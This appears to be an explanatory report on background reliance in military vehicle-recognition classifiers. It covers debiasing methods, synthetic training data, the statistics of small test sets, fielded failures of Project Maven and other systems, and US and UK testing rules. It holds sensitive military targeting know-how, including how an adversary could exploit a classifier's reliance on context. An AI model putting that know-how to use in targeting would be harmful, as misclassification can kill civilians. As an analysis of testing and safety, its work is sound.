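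The averaging isolates the object because the backgrounds differ and the object does not. If each embedding is roughly v_object + v_background, the average over K backgrounds is

anchor ≈ v_object + (1/K) Σ v_background

The second term approaches a constant that is the same for every object, so it carries no information about the class. The variance around that constant shrinks in proportion to 1/K, so with ten backgrounds it is a tenth of what it is with one.

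Zaazou and Thomas then fitted the last layer on two versions of Waterbirds, one with the usual 95% correlation and one with 100%, where every bird stands on its expected background. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Same pictures, ordinary training | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
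| Anchor pretraining | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

The middle row is a control that uses the same pasted pictures but trains the model to predict the class in the ordinary way. For CLIP at 100% correlation, the pictures alone account for 47 of the 67 points gained. The anchors' contribution depends on the starting model. With OpenAI's original CLIP weights, the control reached 87.4%, four points behind the anchors, but with two other sets of weights it was 28 points behind.

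The 100% figure applies only to the images used to fit the last layer. For pretraining, Zaazou and Thomas made pictures by combining cut-out birds and scenes from the two collections that Sagawa and colleagues used to build Waterbirds, leaving out the birds in its validation and test images. The model had therefore already seen waterbirds on land. Both this method and AutoBackSwap work without mismatched examples in the original data because they make their own.

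### Images unlike the pretraining data

Some evidence suggests that the benefit extends beyond Waterbirds. On real photographs of similar-looking birds, worst-group accuracy was more than ten points higher than with the unmodified models. Zaazou and Thomas also pretrained CLIP on cut-out vehicles. They then fitted a last layer to tell cars from trucks in real photographs where every car was on grass and every truck on water. Worst-group accuracy was 30 points higher than with unmodified CLIP, although the pretraining had included no trucks or motorbikes.

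In another experiment, Zaazou and Thomas replaced the anchors with two arbitrary directions, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds. The model still scored 90.2% on the worst group of Waterbirds, but on the real bird photographs it scored 11.7% for one pair of species and 7.1% for the other. A model can therefore score above 90% on Waterbirds and still fail on other pictures. The detail in the original anchors prevents this failure, and it comes from what the frozen model had already learned about birds.

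The main doubt about infrared and radar is that CLIP learned from captioned pictures on the web, so its anchors for a thermal image of a BTR-70 may contain little that separates that vehicle from other armoured vehicles. CLIP made many mistakes even on Alblas and colleagues' visible-light images from Ukraine, and Zaazou and Thomas tested only colour pictures.

SARATR-X, pretrained on radar images, could provide the anchors for radar, but the additive property might then be weaker. Zaazou and Thomas measured this property as the cosine between a scene's embedding and the sum of its parts' embeddings, where 1 means a perfect match. SigLIP 2 scored 0.91 and CLIP 0.82, but a network pretrained by predicting hidden patches, as SARATR-X was, scored 0.73. Even the high scores may overstate additivity, because the embeddings of all natural images point in roughly similar directions.

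The amount of data is less of an obstacle. With only 50 cut-out birds, each pasted onto at least 16 backgrounds per pass, worst-group accuracy stayed within three points of the result with about 5,000. However, the 50 birds came from separate photographs, and 50 neighbouring frames of one vehicle contain much less variety. Rough outlines worked nearly as well as exact ones, but pasting the whole rectangle around the bird lowered the CLIP score from 91.6% to 82.5%. That drop matters for ATRNet-STAR, where engineers would have only rectangles.

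The method has two drawbacks. The frozen layers must stay frozen, because fine-tuning the whole model on the correlated images removed much of the benefit, but a model trained on photographs will probably need some fine-tuning before it works on radar chips. The model also loses most of its ability to recognise scenes. CLIP's accuracy fell from 81% to 1% on pictures of the ocean and from 92% to 1% on canyons. A system that must report the terrain as well as the vehicle would need a second model.

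Another option is a large vision-language model with no training on the task. Roder and Schweighofer told Qwen3-VL to ignore the background, and it scored 70.6% on the worst group of Waterbirds. They report that its accuracy dropped considerably without the instruction, whereas Hosseini and colleagues found that such instructions did not help. CLIP scored only 31.5% on the same images, but on the hardest of the study's dog-breed tasks it beat every method that Roder and Schweighofer trained (79.9% against 66.7% for the best one). They attribute this to the many dog photographs in its pretraining data. This option therefore requires a model pretrained on many pictures of the relevant vehicles.

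### Generating more pictures of military vehicles

Researchers at TNO have tried to enlarge military datasets with image generators. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) had only 8 or 24 training photographs of each of 15 vehicle types, including the Leopard and T-90 tanks. They used FLUX, a general-purpose diffusion model, which makes a picture from a written description by removing noise from a random pattern step by step. FLUX can draw a plausible armoured vehicle but cannot reliably draw a specific one, so they trained a small set of extra weights for each vehicle type on its photographs. They then generated 150 new pictures of each type and trained a detector on the real and generated pictures together.

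They also tested two alternatives. One added pictures rendered from 3D models of the vehicles. The other used the outlines from those renderings to control the pose of the vehicle in the generated picture. The table gives mean average precision on 449 real photographs, counting a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half:

| Training images | 8 photographs per type | 24 photographs per type |
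|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Generated pictures only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Photographs and generated pictures | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Photographs and generated pictures with controlled pose | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| Photographs and 3D renderings | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Photographs, controlled pictures and 3D renderings | 82.7 | 89.3 |

Generated pictures helped most when real photographs were fewest. Even then, 150 generated pictures added 8 points, while 16 more real photographs of each type added 20. Renderings did better than freely generated pictures, but both rendering and controlling pose require a 3D model of every vehicle.

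These figures measure overall accuracy, and the study did not test background reliance. The training and test photographs came from the same web collection, so a vehicle type may have had similar surroundings in both. Sorting the test photographs by terrain would not settle whether accuracy depended on background, because 15 types and four terrains make 60 groups with about seven photographs in each.

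A second TNO study had a clearer domain shift. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles and tested it on camouflaged ones. The score fell from 86.6 to 56.8. They then used two image-editing models, Qwen and Flux, to add camouflage to the training photographs. They also covered parts of the photographs with black bars as a simple baseline. In each case, a quarter of the training images were altered.

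| Altered training images | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Edited with Flux | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Edited with Qwen | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Edited with Qwen after extra training | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

Black bars alone produced nearly six of the 13 points gained with Qwen, so that part of the gain must come from practice with partly hidden vehicles, not from realistic camouflage. Qwen had not learned the specialised camouflage in the multi-spectral column, and its version lowered the score there by 4.5 points. Extra training on 14 pairs of images brought the score back to about where it had started. Editing half the training images raised the multi-spectral score to 79.8 but lowered the score for all camouflage to 64.9.

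Stein and colleagues also measured only overall accuracy. The camouflage edits change the vehicle but keep the original ground, so any link between a vehicle type and its surroundings remains. A model could score higher on half-hidden vehicles by using the visible parts better or by relying more on the scene, and this test can't distinguish between the two.

The third study concerns infrared, where labelled images are scarcer than in visible light. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained image generators to turn colour drone pictures into infrared ones, using three public datasets of matching colour and infrared pictures. They then used the generators to translate colour pictures from two other datasets, and added the results to the training images of a vehicle detector.

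A detector trained only on real infrared images from the first three datasets scored 50.8 on one new dataset and 25.6 on the other, which had larger vehicles and a lower flight height. Adding colour images translated into infrared by the best generator raised these scores to 60.1 and 38.4. Converting the colour images to grey instead gave smaller gains. Real infrared images from the new datasets still produced better detectors than the translated ones, so translation only partly replaces collecting real infrared images.

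The detector in this study had a single class, "vehicle", so the experiment could not show whether the background influences the choice between a tank and a truck. The translated pictures came from the same datasets as the test images, so part of the gain may come from training on those roads and car parks. An army could repeat this only if it already had labelled colour pictures of the area.

### Cues that generated pictures add

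Generated pictures can introduce shortcuts of their own. The risk is greatest when engineers use them only to fill gaps in the data. Suppose engineers fill the 30 empty groups in the table of ten vehicles with generated pictures and leave the other ten groups unchanged. On grass, every real photograph then shows type A, B or C, and every generated picture shows one of the other seven types. A network that can detect signs of generation, such as slightly smooth textures, can use them to separate the two sets without examining the vehicles. It would then misclassify a real photograph of type D on grass as A, B or C, because the photograph lacks those signs.

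The remedy is to process all groups the same way, so that signs of generation do not predict the type. AutoBackSwap does this by recomposing every training image. However, real images in deployment lack the seams of the recomposed training images, which is itself a distribution shift.

Fokkinga and colleagues gave every vehicle type both real and generated pictures, which avoids this problem. But they trained a separate set of weights for each type and labelled each generated picture with the type whose weights produced it. If the weights for one type tend to produce a certain haze or kind of road, that feature predicts the label among the generated pictures. For example, if all eight training photographs of a type show snow, the weights may encode snow as part of the vehicle. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions for new pictures from captions of the real photographs, so the generated scenes may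 also repeat those in the photographs. Fokkinga and colleagues found that FLUX often failed to follow instructions about the viewpoint and drew the vehicle from the front, and it may also fail to follow instructions about terrain.

Other artifacts lie along the border between vehicle and scene. When Fokkinga and colleagues controlled the pose, they supplied outlines for the vehicle but not for the background, which made the two differ in sharpness. They think this did no harm because the vehicles in their photographs are large, but that it might do harm if the vehicles were small or distant. Stein and colleagues warn that editing artifacts can teach a detector spurious features. They removed edited pictures with invented vehicles, missing or enlarged gun barrels, or physically impossible camouflage. They also tried blurring the pictures and passing them through a second generator to even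 out the sharpness, but neither helped consistently.

The heat in translated infrared pictures is invented, because a colour photograph does not show whether an engine has been running. The generator infers it from the vehicles in its training data. If most of those were in traffic, it may give parked vehicles hot engines too. A detector can rely on such details, as Mital and colleagues' detector did.

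Engineers can check a generated training set with Shaya's background-only test before using it. With 15 vehicle types in equal numbers and scenes assigned at random, the network should score about 7%, the rate for guessing. A clearly higher score means the network can identify the vehicles from the generated scenes alone.

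## What a test score can support before operational use

A classifier trained without background cues still has to work in the field, and an army will usually judge it by its score on a limited number of real images. Judging it this way is harder than choosing a network to sort bird photographs, because a wrong answer can kill someone and the images may be too few to show how often the classifier is wrong.

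### Errors with different costs

Accuracy counts every error equally, even though mistaking a bus for an armoured carrier may get its passengers killed, while mistaking a T-62 for a T-72 rarely matters because both are tanks. MSTAR contains no buses, and a network trained in the usual way on its ten military types has to label every vehicle as one of those ten. Its 99% score therefore does not measure how it would treat civilian traffic.

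The share of flagged vehicles that are actually military also depends on the mix of vehicles filmed. Suppose a drone films 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military, and the classifier is right on 95% of each kind. It flags 19 of the military vehicles and 49 of the 980 civilian ones as military, so 72% of the flagged vehicles are civilian. With 99% accuracy on civilian vehicles, that figure would still be about a third. An evaluator therefore needs separate error rates for the two kinds and an estimate of how many of each the system will encounter.

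An analyst who reviews the flagged vehicles can catch some of these errors, but some weapons may already strike without that review. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) describes a New York Times investigation of a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Operators directed the drone to the gas station, and its software then appears to have chosen its target, probably propane tanks, by visual recognition. The software may have recognised the tanks correctly, so the strike is not evidence of a classification error.

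### What 20 images can show

Suppose that a classifier gets 18 of 20 images right for one vehicle type in woodland. Another 20 images from the same woodland would probably give a different score. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true accuracies that fit the result reasonably well. A common version, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of images and z is 1.96. The same 90% score means very different things at different sizes:

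| Correct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

A perfect score also has limits. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n images is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. So 300 images without an error support the claim that the error rate is below about 1%, and a claim that it is below 0.1% needs 3,000 images without an error. If the classifier makes a single error, the 1% claim needs about 470 images.

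These calculations assume that the images are independent, and vehicle images often are not. If the 300 images are ten video frames of each of 30 vehicles, and the classifier gets all ten frames of a vehicle right or all ten wrong, the test has only 30 independent results. The bound on the error rate then rises from 1% to 9.5%. The standard MSTAR test has about 320 chips per vehicle type, but they show a few individual vehicles from many angles on a few patches of grass.

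The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. Three hundred independent images from a dry firing range support a claim about dry firing ranges, and 30,000 would only make that claim more precise.

### The worst group as a pass mark

Worst-group accuracy, the score on the group where a classifier does worst, looks like a natural pass mark for a safety-critical system. But it is the lowest of many uncertain scores, so in a small test it is usually too low. Take five vehicle types on four terrains, which makes 20 groups, with 20 test images in each. Suppose that the true accuracy is 90% in every group. The chance that a particular group scores 75% or less is 4.3%, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

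1 − (1 − 0.043)²⁰ ≈ 0.59

The lowest score would be about 76% on average, although the classifier has no weak terrain at all. An army that required at least 80% in every group would reject this classifier 59% of the time. Lowering the mark reduces these false rejections but lets through more classifiers that really do have a weak terrain:

| Images per group | Required score in every group | Chance that the sound classifier fails | Chance that a group with a true accuracy of 70% passes |
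|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 59% | 24% |
| 20 | 70% | 5% | 61% |
| 100 | 80% | 2% | 2% |

With 100 images per group the test separates the two cases well, but it needs 2,000 independent images instead of 400.

In the table, a classifier passes unless the test shows a weakness. When errors can kill people, it makes more sense to require evidence that the classifier is accurate enough in every group, for instance that the lower end of each group's interval exceeds 80%. With 20 images per group, only a perfect 20 out of 20 would meet that condition. A classifier with a true accuracy of 90% would get a perfect score in 12% of groups and almost never in all 20 groups. Even one with a true accuracy of 99.9% would fail about a third of the time, so under the stricter rule a test of this size would rarely approve a classifier that is not nearly perfect.

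A small test can detect background reliance better than it can measure accuracy if it uses the same vehicles on both backgrounds. Suppose a classifier gets 18 of 20 vehicles right on their usual ground and 12 right after a background swap, and all six changes are from right to wrong. If the swap made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and all six would go in the same direction about 3% of the time (2 × ½⁶). The same scores from two separate sets of 20 vehicles would be weaker evidence, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The comparison still needs the pasting control described for radar chips.

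### When the surroundings are legitimate evidence

A pass mark for each terrain treats any dependence on the ground as a weakness, and not everyone would accept that. The case for using the background follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds suggested by the scene by the strength of the evidence from the vehicle:

odds of tank = (tanks per truck in such scenes) × (how much better the image fits a tank than a truck)

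A blurred shape that fits a tank three times as well as a truck has a 75% chance of being a tank if the two are equally common. If tanks outnumber trucks four to one on that kind of ground, the odds rise to 12 to 1, or 92%. For a sharp image that fits a tank 200 times as well, the same scene raises the chance only from 99.5% to 99.9%. Context therefore helps most with small, blurred or half-hidden vehicles, which are common in military images, so forbidding its use would lose correct answers.

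Commanders reason in the same way about whole areas. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the US military's main AI program, recounts an argument she heard about a war in the Pacific. According to this argument, civilian ships would have had time to leave a declared section of sea, so an algorithm that can only detect that a vessel is present might be good enough. She adds that a force using this approach would have to be very careful about its own ships.

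The first objection is that an opponent chooses where to put its vehicles. Suppose it parks tanks on a road where trucks had outnumbered tanks nine to one. The classifier now puts the odds that the same blurred shape is a tank at 3 to 9, so it calls the shape a truck with 75% confidence. Xiao and colleagues' search for the worst background showed how far someone might take this if they could test many scenes against a network.

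A classifier that has learned to associate armoured vehicles with barracks is more likely to mistake a civilian delivery van at the gate for an armoured vehicle. Location can also mislead without a classifier, as in the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war in 2026. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval installation and had been inside its perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. The strike killed at least 168 people. Former officials blamed outdated human-curated data rather than AI, but the Pentagon had given no official explanation.

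When a classifier uses the background, an analyst may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the classifier has already combined the shape and the scene into odds of 12 to 1, and an analyst who knows the area is a firing range multiplies the odds by four again. The analyst arrives at 48 to 1, four times the correct odds. If the classifier used only the vehicle, the analyst could account for the location once, using current intelligence.

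The most important objection to using context with this field's datasets is that a classifier needs the ratio of tanks to trucks in the place where it will work, but learns the ratio in its training images. That ratio reflects where somebody parked the vehicles for a radar flight. The differences in grass behind the MSTAR vehicles have nothing to do with where an army would put a T-72. For classifiers trained on these datasets, background reliance is therefore a fault even if one accepts the argument for context. It might be defensible for a system trained on recent images from its own theatre, provided that somebody keeps checking that the ratio still holds.

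### Accuracy in new conditions

Reports from real systems show large falls in accuracy when conditions change, but they rarely give enough detail to identify the cause.

The best-known case is an experimental US Air Force program that recognised missiles. Major General Daniel Simpson described its test in 2021, as reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It was then right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above.

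The 90% was the program's confidence during the failed test, though people often retell the case as a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. Simpson gave no figure for its accuracy under the original conditions. The gap between confidence and accuracy is arguably worse than a fall in accuracy, because operators could not have used the program's confidence as a warning that conditions had changed. Simpson blamed the training data. He did not mention the background, and the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the case is not evidence for or against background reliance.

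The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and it is now a targeting platform that all US combatant commands use. In its first field test, in Somalia, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. The special operators disconnected it at first but later found some use for it. During one raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

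Manson described two later failures in an interview with The Wire China. Algorithms that had become good enough in desert conditions fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where "the objects were different, the background was largely green". In Ukraine in 2022, scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms failed to recognise tanks, could not tell intact tanks from ones with their turrets blown off, and missed objects in snow.

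Among these reports, the Philippine case comes closest to attributing poor accuracy to the background. But the objects changed along with the terrain, so the case does not show how accurate the algorithms would have been on familiar objects in front of jungle.

The figures that journalists quote most often come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. York (2024), in the Kyiv Independent, gives them as rates of identifying a tank, with 84% for soldiers, about 60% for Maven and 30% for Maven in snow. Air Force Times describes the same data as accuracy on objects in general, with the score falling below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Neither account gives the cause of the drop, the number of images or the soldiers' score in snow. Snow changes the ground, but it also covers vehicles, lowers contrast and comes with cloud and poor light. Soldiers may show some of the same drop. Manson reports that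 Maven's staff found it hard to test the algorithms partly because they had no human baseline.

In Ukraine, the military collected more satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had the companies retrain their algorithms. The scores then began to recover, which suggests that the original training data were at least part of the problem. Retraining may also have created a new problem, because a network that learns tanks from a column on one road could learn to rely on the road. Manson does not mention anyone checking for this. Each retrained version is also a new classifier, so test scores from the previous version do not carry over to it.

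Since 2023 the US military has collected many images of Chinese vessels, and its algorithms have recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration, but Manson says that accuracy is still below what anyone would want. On a boat with a single camera, a drop of sea spray can interrupt the tracking. She also says that automatic target recognition on board drones has not been successful, partly because the software was late and hard to fit to many kinds of drone.

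Ihor Matviyuk, a drone maker in Ukraine, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works well in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. His company, Aero Center, leaves the decision to strike to a human operator.

### What the rules ask of a test

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). It requires "rigorous" verification and "realistic" testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The tests should provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected in realistic environments, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. They should also provide confidence that the weapon will stay within the time, area and environmental limits its commander intended, and that it is robust enough to minimise the probability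 and consequences of failures.

These clauses cover background reliance in principle. An opponent who parks tanks among trucks is taking a practicable countermeasure, and a weapon that relies on the background would fail there. But the clauses do not mention backgrounds, and they do not specify a number of images, a confidence level or a comparison between terrains. A test team could meet them with one average score from a single realistic site. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, points out that the wording also became weaker in 2023. The earlier version required the tests to "ensure" these things, and the new one requires them to "provide sufficient confidence".

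It is also unclear whether the directive covers a program that only marks objects on an analyst's screen, since such a program is not obviously a weapon system. Yet Kraus quotes an officer who described approving Maven's suggestions with a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept.", and the general who led Maven's early use for Ukraine agreed that it was a weapons system.

The rule is being revised. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that orders faster adoption of AI by the military and an update of the autonomous-weapons policy (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish-language copy of a Bloomberg story, puts the deadline at 90 days, which would have been early September. But Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*,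 relaying the Washington Post, describes the revision as still under way after the September UN talks in Geneva.

Other recent changes make test results more important. A revised US targeting doctrine, approved in April, foresees systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon responded that a human remains in the loop for critical decisions. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt, a plan for a command devoted to autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the project's office will prototype a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A new joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment, so the unit that tests a system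 will also use it.

Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* reports that US and Russian diplomats at the Geneva talks removed a requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way from the draft text. They also removed a provision for a person to check certain targets identified by AI. The text is a draft, not a treaty, and countries will discuss the next steps in November.

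Britain's Ministry of Defence has its own directive on dependable AI, JSP 936. Defence minister Luke Pollard has told Parliament that Britain will use autonomous weapons with "context-appropriate human involvement" and legal, safety and control safeguards, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. A classifier could satisfy this commitment about control without being tested on unfamiliar terrain.

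In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten had identified risks in operational use. Officials on four projects said that their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The ten projects are a small sample of the more than 300 at the Pentagon. Even if the auditors had chosen them at random, a result of three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 11% to 60%.

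Monitoring matters because people discovered Maven's failures in the Philippines and Ukraine while using it there. To catch background reliance, monitors would need to regularly sample the system's answers, including vehicles it failed to flag, and record what each object was and what ground it stood on, as well as counting errors.
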